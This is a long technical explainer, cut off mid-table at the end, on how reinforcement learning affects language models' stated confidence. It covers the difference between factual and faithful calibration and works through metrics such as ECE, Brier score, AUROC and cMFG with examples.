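# Training language models to state calibrated uncertainty: reinforcement learning with the model's own judgements as feedback

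## How a language model comes to state its confidence, and why ordinary training distorts it

A language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it answers a question, it can also state how sure it is, either as a number ("90% confident") or as a hedge such as "probably". This confidence is usually called calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so about nine in ten of the answers given with 90% confidence should be correct. Language models are often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident, and the reinforcement learning that has made them strong at mathematics and programming tends to make them even more confident. Researchers are now trying to correct this with more reinforcement learning, using a reward that depends on the stated confidence as well as the answer.

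### Three ways to read a model's confidence

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one at random, in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response ends. A whole response is called a completion. Because each token is picked at random, two completions of the same prompt can disagree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The signs that the model was guessing appeared only when the replies were compared.

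The token probabilities themselves offer one reading of confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer y to a question q:

Conf(y) = π(y₁ | q) × π(y₂ | q, y₁) × π(y₃ | q, y₁, y₂) × …

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a token given everything before it. The product is a sensible measure of confidence when the whole answer is one token, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test. For longer answers it can be too low, because the same answer can be phrased in several ways. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) note in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If these have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the model names Paris nine times in ten, but no phrasing scores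 above 0.5. For reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, the product tends to be too high. The working has usually settled the answer before the answer's own tokens begin, so those tokens look almost certain even when the working was bad. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that this inflated the confidence they read from answer tokens.

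Sampling several answers to the same question avoids the problem of phrasing, because differently worded versions of an answer can be counted together. Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 completions per question, reduce each to a short answer, and take the share of the most common one as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 amount to "Paris", 10 to "Rome" and 5 to "Berlin", the confidence is 70%. This requires 50 completions instead of one. Agreement also measures only how stable the answer is, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 100%. A model that has no trouble with primes could still get a low score when asked to name any prime below 208, because it can give many different correct answers. Still, agreement is the usual estimate of a model's intrinsic confidence, meaning how sure it is as judged by its own behaviour. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) use it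 this way in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*.

One can also ask the model how confident it is. Its reply, called its expressed confidence, takes only a few extra tokens, is available from any model that produces text, and needs no explanation for the reader. But the reply is sampled like the rest of the model's text, and nothing in the sampling ties "90%" to the token probabilities or to the agreement among repeated answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that the stated numbers clustered on effectively fewer than ten values, so that right and wrong answers ended up with the same confidence. The clustering was already visible in a model that had had no reinforcement learning.

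### One step of reinforcement learning

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text, which yields a base model. They later apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces completions, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring completions more probable. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. GRPO compares completions of the same prompt with one another. The table shows a group of four, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each completion also includes a stated confidence.

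| Completion | Answer | Stated confidence | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 95% | 1 | +0.5 |
| B | correct | 90% | 1 | +0.5 |
| C | wrong | 90% | 0 | −0.5 |
| D | wrong | 70% | 0 | −0.5 |

A completion's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of its group. Here the mean is 0.5, so A and B each have an advantage of +0.5, and C and D each have −0.5. The update changes the model's parameters so that the tokens of A and B become somewhat more probable after this prompt and the tokens of C and D somewhat less. A limit on the size of the change keeps one batch from altering the model too much. If all four completions had been correct, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the comparison. In practice, groups are often larger; *DeepSeekMath* used 64 completions per question.

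The original algorithm also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the table that is also 0.5, so the advantages become +1 and −1. This division alone can distort confidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the probability that disturbing one gene would strongly affect a given feature of cells. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. With the division, predicted and observed frequencies differed by 29 percentage points on average; without it, they differed by about 4, and accuracy was practically the same. This happens because, once the predictions cluster above 50%, rewards vary more across the group when the event fails to happen than when it happens. Dividing by the larger standard deviation shrinks the penalty for confidently predicting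 an event that doesn't happen. Liu and colleagues also leave out the division.

### Why a reward for correct answers favours guessing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It suits mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of marking, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. They also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

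Under GRPO, this steadily pushes the model away from admitting ignorance, because an admission's advantage is negative whenever another completion in the group is correct and is never positive. Suppose three completions in a group of four are "I don't know" and the fourth is a lucky guess. The mean reward is 0.25, so the guess has an advantage of +0.75 and each admission has −0.25. If the guess had been wrong, all four would have scored 0 and nothing would have changed.

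The reward does not depend on the stated confidence. In the table, A would have had the same advantage if it had said 5%, and D if it had said 99%. That alone would let the numbers drift down as easily as up, but they tend to go up, and the table shows one possible reason. The update acts on every token of a completion, including the confidence, so it makes "95%" more probable and "70%" less, while its two effects on "90%" roughly cancel. Average confidence rises as long as right answers tend to come with higher numbers. Ma and colleagues derive the same result in general form, and show that for an overconfident model the push towards accuracy then works against the push towards calibration.

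They also argue that RLVR drives a model to put all its probability on a single correct completion, which would raise the confidence measured from token probabilities or repeated answers. But a model that spread its probability over several correct completions would get the same reward, so the reward allows this collapse without requiring it. The measured trend is still consistent with their argument. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on a set of hard competition problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

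Accuracy usually rises during the same training, so the gap between confidence and accuracy can narrow even as the model states higher confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a base model of 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages. On questions of that kind, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.53 to 0.37. That calibration is still poor, because a model with 63% accuracy would show the same gap if it claimed to be certain every time. Its stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely moved and the gap grew from 0.40 to 0.46. In the MIT EECS article *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, co-author Isha Puri says that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. The results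 support this for unfamiliar questions, and less clearly for the kind the model trained on.

Models that learn from human preferences become overconfident by another route. Their reward typically comes from a second model that predicts which answers people will like, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Training to predict text has no such bias. In more than 650 experiments that measured confidence from repeated answers, Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all base models, including small ones, were well calibrated when they answered without written reasoning, whereas many models with further training were overconfident. They suggest that a base model that puts 70% on answers that are right 60% of the time could predict its training text better by lowering the 70%, and that training tends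 to find improvements that easy. In one family of models they traced, the version trained to imitate example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version further trained on preferences did not.

### From prompting to training

Systematic work on getting models to report their own confidence goes back to 2022, when Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had models of up to 52 billion parameters propose an answer, then measured the probability the models gave to "True" when asked whether it was correct. With a few worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were reasonably calibrated. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right, using 30 sampled answers per question to establish how often the model was right. This worked well on trivia, which the models were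 trained on, but calibration was often poor on new subjects.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. Each training label was GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of problem, so an easy multiplication problem among hard ones got too low a label. After training on addition and subtraction, the stated confidence had a lower mean squared error than token probabilities on questions with several right answers (0.220 against 0.374), but a higher one on multiplication and division (0.155 against 0.104).

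A year later, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) showed that chat models could often do this without any special training. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.024, against 0.078 for probabilities estimated from ten sampled answers per question. The paper used these estimates because the companies mostly did not disclose token probabilities, so it was comparing asking a model once with counting its repeated answers. Claude 1 did worse when it stated its confidence on science questions, and Llama 2 improved only by some measures. None of the models in these studies had been through the training that produces today's reasoning models.

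Lin and colleagues used supervised learning, in which the model imitates given labels, partly because it was easier to run through OpenAI's interface. They considered reinforcement learning more principled, with a reward that is highest when the model states an honest probability. In 2025, Damani and colleagues built such a method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts a penalty for misplaced confidence from the reward for a correct answer. Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), from Liu and colleagues in 2026, also uses the model's judgement of its own performance to set how strongly a good completion is reinforced.

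A developer who trains a model this way must first decide whether its stated confidence should match how often its answers are right (factual calibration) or how sure its own behaviour suggests it is (faithful calibration). That choice determines what to measure, and the measure guides the choice of reward. The developer can then add the model's self-judgement to the feedback, watch for signs of failure during training, and turn the resulting numbers into ordinary language. The last step is to check whether the answers are still as accurate as before, whether the model says it doesn't know when it should, and whether it can judge its own answers on subjects that were not in the training.

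## Deciding what the stated confidence should match: the facts or the model's own belief

Suppose a model answers a question, and someone then asks it the same question 20 more times. The original answer is right or wrong, and the repeats agree with it or vary. Faithful calibration compares the stated confidence only with the repeats, so it treats the four cases like this:

| Original answer | Repeats that agree | Faithful confidence | What the user gets |
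|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 of 20 | 100% | Certainty about a right answer |
| Wrong | 20 of 20 | 100% | Certainty about a wrong answer |
| Right | 8 of 20 | 40% | Doubt about a right answer |
| Wrong | 8 of 20 | 40% | Doubt about a wrong answer |

A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times and states 100% confidence is perfectly faithful to its own belief, but it is badly wrong about the facts and will mislead a user who trusts it.

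Factual calibration can only be judged over many answers. Suppose the repeats all agree on each of 100 questions, and the model gets 80 of them right. If nothing else separates the right answers from the wrong ones, a factually calibrated model would state 80% confidence for all 100, and a faithful one would state 100%. Stating 90% would miss both targets by 10 points. The two targets are the same only if agreement among the repeats matches accuracy, which Nakkiran and colleagues found more often in base models than in the further-trained models that most people use.

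### How the faithful target began

The faithful target goes back to *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), by Yona, Aharoni and Geva. They split a response into assertions and give each one two scores between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the assertion after seeing only the response, so "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" scores lower than "He was born in 1961". Intrinsic confidence is high if the model rarely contradicts the assertion when asked again. For a response with n assertions:

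faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Needless hedging lowers faithfulness as much as missing hedges do. If the model states something flatly (decisiveness 1.0) but has an intrinsic confidence of only 0.4, the faithfulness is 0.4. It is also 0.4 if the model hedges heavily (decisiveness 0.4) on something it would repeat every time (intrinsic confidence 1.0).

Yona and her co-authors tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on search queries and on questions about films, books and people, many of them obscure. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, even when they gave conflicting answers to the same question. Their faithfulness scores, averaged over levels of confidence, were between 0.52 and 0.57. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5 on this measure. Telling the models to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra,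 but most of the others barely improved. The models often hedged on answers they were sure of.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in 16 models across ten sets of questions. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 with an ordinary prompt, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several prompts for each set. Newer models have the problem too. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 paper on RLMF, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.61 and 0.70 on a revised version of the score, even with a prompt written to bring out faithful hedging.

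### Estimating intrinsic confidence from repeated answers

All these scores depend on an estimate of intrinsic confidence. In the RLMF paper, Liu and colleagues estimate it separately for each sentence of a response:

1. Sample 20 more responses to the same question.
2. Show a second language model, the judge, the sentence and one of the 20 responses, and ask whether the two are consistent. Do this for every response.
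3. Turn each verdict into an inconsistency score: 0 for yes, 0.5 for not applicable, 1 for no.
4. Average the 20 scores and subtract the result from 1.

For example, a model might write "The film came out in 1994". If nine of the 20 new responses also give 1994, six discuss the film without giving a date, and five give another year, the judge should return 9 yes, 6 not applicable and 5 no. The average inconsistency is then (9 × 0 + 6 × 0.5 + 5 × 1) / 20 = 0.4, so the intrinsic confidence is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

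This number depends heavily on how the six undated responses are scored. Under the 2024 definition, only contradictions count against a sentence, which would give 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Counting only the responses that support the sentence would give 9/20 = 0.45. The judge's prompt also matters, because in the RLMF paper it ends with "Answer Yes or No", although the scoring has a third value. If the judge kept to those two options, it would have to count each undated response as either supporting or contradicting the sentence, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75.

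The judges appear to be reliable on clear cases. Liu and colleagues checked 300 verdicts from their judge, Qwen3-32B, and found nearly all correct. In the 2024 study, Yona and colleagues labelled 100 examples themselves, and the resulting confidence scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those from their judge. It is harder to decide what should count as agreement. If a model says that Barack Obama was born in "Hawaii" half the time and in "Honolulu, Hawaii" the other half, the answers disagree under a rule that requires each to imply the other, but agree under a rule that only requires them not to contradict each other.

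An estimate from 20 responses is also somewhat noisy. If the model would support a sentence 60% of the time and contradict it otherwise, the standard error is about 11 percentage points.

### Does agreement measure belief?

The estimate changes with the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1. Repeated samples will match the more likely answer 100% of the time at a temperature of 0, 69% at 0.5, 60% at 1 and 55% at 2. The model's parameters are the same in each case, so it would be odd to say that its belief had changed. A temperature of 1 is the natural choice because it leaves the model's probabilities as they are. Liu and colleagues generally use it in the RLMF paper, but for the Qwen3 models they use the developer's recommended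 settings.

Liu and colleagues' earlier paper *MetaFaith* collected the 20 responses by beam search, which looks for the most likely whole responses instead of drawing them at random. Each response counts equally, even if the model would produce one half the time and another once in a thousand attempts. The share that agree therefore does not estimate how often the model would agree with itself.

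The wording and layout of a question also affect the model's confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions and found that both accuracy and confidence changed with the order. A prompt that invites less precise answers should also raise agreement between repeated answers, since a model that alternates between 1961 and 1962 can answer "the early 1960s" every time.

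Some of these differences may matter little in practice. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the models' own answers, with hedges added to reflect how much those answers varied. The benefit held across different ways of sampling. A narrower definition of confidence also avoids much of the difficulty. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), Yona, Geva and Matias take "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. This can be tested once the prompt and sampling settings are fixed, and it is a weaker claim than saying that the model is reporting a belief.

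If a model had a single level of belief, different ways of measuring it should give similar results. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared three. They tested seven models on five sets of questions, including competition mathematics, legal reasoning and expert-level science, with 756 to 1,000 questions per set. They split the models' written working into steps, had a judge score how decisive each step sounded, and estimated the confidence behind it in three ways:

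- **Token probabilities:** how strongly the model favoured its likeliest tokens while writing the step.
- **Hidden states:** token probabilities weighted with the help of the model's internal activations, with doubt carried forward from earlier steps.
- **Agreement:** how many of ten new continuations, all starting from the same earlier steps, were consistent with the step the model originally wrote.

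Most faithfulness scores fell between 0.64 and 0.78. The table gives averages for the two models compared most fully, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and the larger QwQ-32B.

| Model | Token probabilities | Hidden states | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.660 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.759 | 0.734 | 0.674 |

The smaller model is more faithful by two of the estimates and slightly less faithful by agreement. Across whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the confidence from token probabilities, but only 0.10 with agreement. The estimates also gave different average levels of confidence. On a set of very hard expert questions, of which QwQ-32B got 11% right, its average confidence was 0.61 by token probabilities, 0.82 by hidden states and 0.70 by agreement.

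Part of this disagreement comes from how the estimates work. The token-probability measure does not naturally range from 0 to 1, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap it at 1. A different divisor would give different faithfulness scores. A new continuation can also differ from the original step because there are several sound ways to continue, so a difference is weak evidence that the model doubts its final answer. Even so, the results make it hard to treat agreement as the standard for the other estimates.

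In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues left other estimators out of their main experiments because, in early tests, those estimators matched the decisiveness of the models' words poorly. This is worrying in a study of whether words match confidence, because it favours the estimator that makes models look most faithful. In the reasoning models that Gani and colleagues tested, agreement gave the lowest scores of the three estimators.

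There is better evidence that models have some internal signal of confidence that affects what they do. Kumaran and colleagues gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded their confidence, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. Low confidence predicted abstention, and its effect was about ten times as large as those of the alternative explanations they tested. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also changed the internal activations. Pushing the activations towards the pattern typical of confident answers made the model abstain less, and pushing them the other way made it abstain more.

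However, neither token probabilities nor the model's own report captured the whole signal. Each helped predict abstention even after accounting for the other. Kumaran and colleagues also found that the activations contained a richer representation of confidence than either measure conveyed. They did not test agreement among repeated answers, but it would be surprising if that alone captured the whole signal.

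### The case for each target

The faithful target has a practical advantage because it needs no answer key. A developer can compare the confidence a model states with the answers it gives when asked the same question repeatedly, although the comparison still needs a judge.

Honesty is also an argument for matching the model's own belief. In the 2024 paper, Yona and colleagues imagine a model trained on conspiracy theories that has become sure of a false claim. To be factually calibrated, it might have to say "I think so, but I'm really not sure", which would misrepresent how sure it is. Whether that counts against factual calibration depends on what the stated confidence is for. Someone asking about the dose of a medicine wants to know whether the dose is right, and has little use for knowing how firmly the model holds a mistaken view.

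A model can also be faithful in an unhelpful way. If it gives the same answer every time and always claims to be certain, it has a faithfulness of 1 on every response, however often it is wrong. Rewarding only correct answers does not prevent this.

In their 2026 position paper, Yona and colleagues make the fullest case for the faithful target. They argue that models have become more accurate on factual questions mainly by learning more facts, and much less by recognising what they don't know. They doubt that models can ever perfectly separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Good factual calibration would not solve this, since a model that is right 60% of the time can state 60% confidence in every answer and be perfectly calibrated without telling the user which answers to doubt.

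They use a simulation to show what this means for a model that tries to avoid errors by declining to answer. It contains 25,000 artificial answers, a quarter of them wrong, with almost perfectly calibrated confidence scores. A random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one 71% of the time, which is typical of published results. To bring errors down from 25% to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. If the scores ranked such pairs correctly 85% of the time, around the best they found in the literature for realistic factual questions, the model would still have to withhold about 28% of them.

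They propose keeping uncertain answers and hedging them. They redefine a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge becomes a hypothesis for the user to check. If the model is consistently wrong, its error is still a hallucination, even though the stated confidence faithfully reflects the model's belief. They call these errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them.

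The redefinition alone does not make any answer more accurate, so any benefit must come from what the hedges tell users. The argument for that benefit relies on factual calibration. Yona and colleagues describe a set of answers in which the model has 60% confidence, and assume that 60% of them are right. If only 30% were right, the same hedge would be just as faithful but would mislead the user.

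They also argue that the faithful target is achievable in principle, because the model already contains everything it needs to meet it. That is more plausible than expecting the model to recognise every false belief. But they assume that internal confidence is a single number that the model only has to detect and put into words, and the results from Gani and from Kumaran suggest that there may be no such number.

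In their position paper, Yona and colleagues respond to several likely objections. One is that users prefer decisive answers. They reply that a model can flag a single date or line of code as uncertain without hedging everything else. Another objection is that models may contain a hidden representation of truth that better methods could extract. Yona and colleagues support that research but doubt that such a representation covers the many obscure facts on which models make mistakes. They also deny that their proposal would divert effort from making models more knowledgeable, since developers already have strong reasons to do that.

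Some studies found that reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models, which has been cited as evidence that progress is possible. Gani and colleagues got less encouraging results when they compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level questions, the fine-tuned model's wording was less decisive (0.46, down from 0.80), even though its confidence by the hidden-state measure was higher (0.89, up from 0.84). Faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.53. This training imitated another model's reasoning, so reinforcement learning might have a different effect. Prompts that had made ordinary chat models more faithful also did almost nothing for the reasoning models.

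### How far the two targets conflict

The example of the 100 unanimous answers shows that the targets can conflict, but how much they do so in practice is less clear. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues applied three methods designed for factual calibration to four models on four sets of questions. Before that, faithfulness was between 0.51 and 0.62. It fell to between 0.17 and 0.29 with a prompt that makes the model set out facts and reflect on them first, and to between 0.10 and 0.17 with SAR, which estimates uncertainty by giving more weight to the most relevant tokens.

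Those drops probably overstate the harm to faithfulness. SAR is a way of calculating confidence and does not by itself reword the answer, so the drops may come partly from the change in how confidence is measured. The scores are also suspiciously low. For answers that make one claim each, with intrinsic confidence spread over the whole range, even a model that sounded certain when it was unsure and doubtful when it was sure would score about 0.25. Scores below that suggest that much of the range contained few or no answers. The third method, which rescales the model's probabilities to fit its accuracy, did no consistent harm. It raised faithfulness in eight of the 16 comparisons and lowered it in five.

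A developer with reliable answers to train on can aim directly for factual calibration, which is the more useful target for most users. Without reliable answers, faithfulness may be the only available target, and its value to users then depends on how well the model's agreement with itself tracks the truth. In the RLMF paper, Liu and colleagues include both targets in the reward but weight faithfulness much more heavily, and they say that the right priority depends on the application.

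## Measuring whether confidence and reality agree

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions, and each gets six right. Model A states 0.6 confidence in every answer. Model B states 0.9 in its six right answers and 0.5 in its four wrong ones. The most widely reported measure of calibration gives model A a perfect score and model B a poor one, even though most people would prefer model B because its confidence shows which answers to trust.

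### Three measures on ten answers

In the formulas below, N is the number of answers, qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and aᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A single answer has no accuracy between 0 and 1, so the calculation first sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence. Damani and colleagues use ten bins, which is common. With nₘ answers in bin m:

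ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Model A's answers all fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Model B's answers fall in two bins. The six answers at 0.9 confidence are all correct, a gap of 0.1, and the four at 0.5 are all wrong, a gap of 0.5. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

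Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (qᵢ − aᵢ)²

This gives (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24 for model A and (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.5²) / 10 = 0.106 for model B. Lower scores are better, and a model that always states a confidence of 0.5 gets 0.25 regardless of its accuracy.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

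AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Pairing each of six right answers with each of four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. Model A states the same confidence for both answers in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Model B states higher confidence for the right answer in every pair, so its AUROC is 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
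| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.26 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.106 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A achieves its perfect ECE just by stating its overall accuracy every time. Model B's numbers are miscalibrated, but if the pattern held on new questions, replacing every 0.9 with 1 and every 0.5 with 0 would make all three measures perfect. No replacement could do this for model A, since it gives the same number to right and wrong answers.

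The Brier score takes account of both calibration and separation. If every answer in a group has the same stated confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − separation + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Separation is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. For model A the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.24, and for model B it is 0.106 − 0.24 + 0.24. The last term depends only on how often the model is right, so comparing Brier scores between models of different accuracy is risky. A model that always states its own accuracy as its confidence scores 0.24 if it is right 60% of the time and 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time, though its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases.

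Real results can conflict, as the invented ones do. Damani and colleagues took one model trained with a reward for correct answers only and attached confidence to its HotpotQA answers in several ways. The answers were the same each time, and 63.0% were right. The last row of the table is a calculation for comparison.

| Source of the confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
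| Linear formula fitted to the model's activations | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Second language model trained as a classifier | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Always 0.63 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

The token probabilities are the best of these at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they are the worst calibrated. The linear formula has a fairly good ECE, but its Brier score is slightly worse than that of a constant. Which method ranks best can therefore depend on the metric.

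AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions with 0.9 confidence and 90% accuracy, and 50 hard ones with 0.1 confidence and 10% accuracy. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 100 questions but 0.5 within each set, because its confidence separates easy questions from hard ones but does not separate right answers from wrong ones within a set. A high AUROC on a mixed test may therefore be of little help to a user whose questions are all similarly difficult.

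### Reliability diagrams and the effect of binning

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence in that bin. A perfectly calibrated model has all its points on the diagonal. A model is overconfident where its points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it. Model A has a single point, on the diagonal at 0.6. Model B has one point just above the diagonal (confidence 0.9, accuracy 1) and another far below it (confidence 0.5, accuracy 0). ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers at each point. The diagram shows the direction of each error, which ECE discards, but it can mislead unless it also shows how many answers each point represents.

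Wide bins can hide calibration errors because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel out. Merging bins can never raise ECE, but it can lower it. If all of model B's answers were in one bin, their average confidence would be 0.74 and their accuracy 0.6, so the model's ECE would fall from 0.26 to 0.14.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each holds so few answers that its accuracy is partly luck. A perfectly calibrated model with 100 answers spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.10 on average. With 1,000 answers, this falls to about 0.03. On a small test, it is therefore hard to tell slight miscalibration from perfect calibration, and a difference of a few hundredths in ECE between two models may be noise.

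The exact bin edges matter too, particularly because models tend to state the same few numbers, as Fan and colleagues found. Suppose a model states 0.90 on 100 answers, all of them right, and 0.95 on another 100, of which 85 are right. If 0.90 falls in the bin below the top one, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.10 in each bin, so the ECE is 0.10. If 0.90 falls in the top bin, the two groups merge, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.925, and the ECE is 0. For a model that uses only a few values, it is better to give each value its own bin.

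### Measuring faithfulness

As before, the faithfulness of one response is 1 minus the mean gap between expressed and intrinsic confidence. If a response has two sentences, with expressed confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 and intrinsic confidences of 0.8 and 0.3, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.4, so the faithfulness is 0.75.

The simplest score for a whole test is the average over all responses. Yona and colleagues point out that this average depends heavily on how consistent a model is. If a model always sounds completely certain, its average faithfulness equals its average intrinsic confidence, so a model that nearly always repeats its answers can score 0.9 without ever hedging. Their alternative, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), gives every level of intrinsic confidence the same weight. It sorts the responses into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, each 0.1 wide, finds the average faithfulness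 f in each bin, and averages the ten results:

cMFG = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₀) / 10

In the RLMF paper, Liu and colleagues identify two faults in cMFG. First, some bins may contain few or no responses, so the evaluator has to rely on a small sample or fill in an arbitrary value. Second, the score can be too low for a model whose intrinsic confidence covers only part of the range. For example, if a perfectly faithful model's intrinsic confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1, four bins score 1. If the evaluator fills the six empty bins with 0.5, the model gets a cMFG of 0.7.

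Their revised score, cMFG*, works like this:

1. Sort the responses by intrinsic confidence and cut the list into ten groups of equal size.
2. Find the average faithfulness f in each group.
3. Measure each group's width w, the stretch of intrinsic confidence it covers. Boundaries between groups lie halfway between the nearest responses on either side, and the outer boundaries are the lowest and highest values in the data.
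4. Average the groups in proportion to their widths:

cMFG* = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₀f₁₀) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀)

No group can be empty, and the score ignores confidence levels the model never reaches, so the perfectly faithful model now gets 1. An earlier measure, adaptive calibration error, also uses equal-sized groups, but Liu and colleagues believe that weighting such groups by width is new.

The revision changes some rankings as well as the overall level of the scores. Gemini 3 Flash scores higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on cMFG (0.59 to 0.54) but lower on cMFG* (0.66 to 0.70). Two earlier methods for making Llama 3.1 8B more faithful also switch order, though their cMFG* scores differ by only 0.01. Liu and colleagues say that the two measures give the same qualitative ordering, which is true of their own method's lead but not of these comparisons.

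The new measure has its own weakness when most responses have the same intrinsic confidence. For example, an easy test might produce 1,000 responses, 970 with an intrinsic confidence of exactly 1 and 30 spread evenly from 0 to 1. The lowest group of 100 would contain those 30 and 70 of the responses at 1, so it would span the whole range. The other nine groups would have no width, so they would not affect the score. If the model always claims certainty, its cMFG* is the average faithfulness in the lowest group, (30 × 0.5 + 70 × 1) / 100 = 0.85. The original cMFG would be about 0.5, although nine of its ten bins would contain only three responses each. Equal-sized groups make each group's average about equally reliable, but they do not guarantee that the final score gives all levels of confidence equal weight.

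### What uninformative confidence can score

Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the baseline cMFG score for a model that always answers decisively or whose decisiveness is random. Liu and colleagues repeat the figure for expressed confidence that is random or constant. The figure is correct for a model that always expresses certainty, but not for every constant level of confidence or every way of choosing it at random.

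Suppose intrinsic confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the model always states a constant c, the average gap is (c² + (1 − c)²) / 2, which is smallest when c is 0.5. For two independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap is one third. That gives these scores:

| Stated confidence | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|
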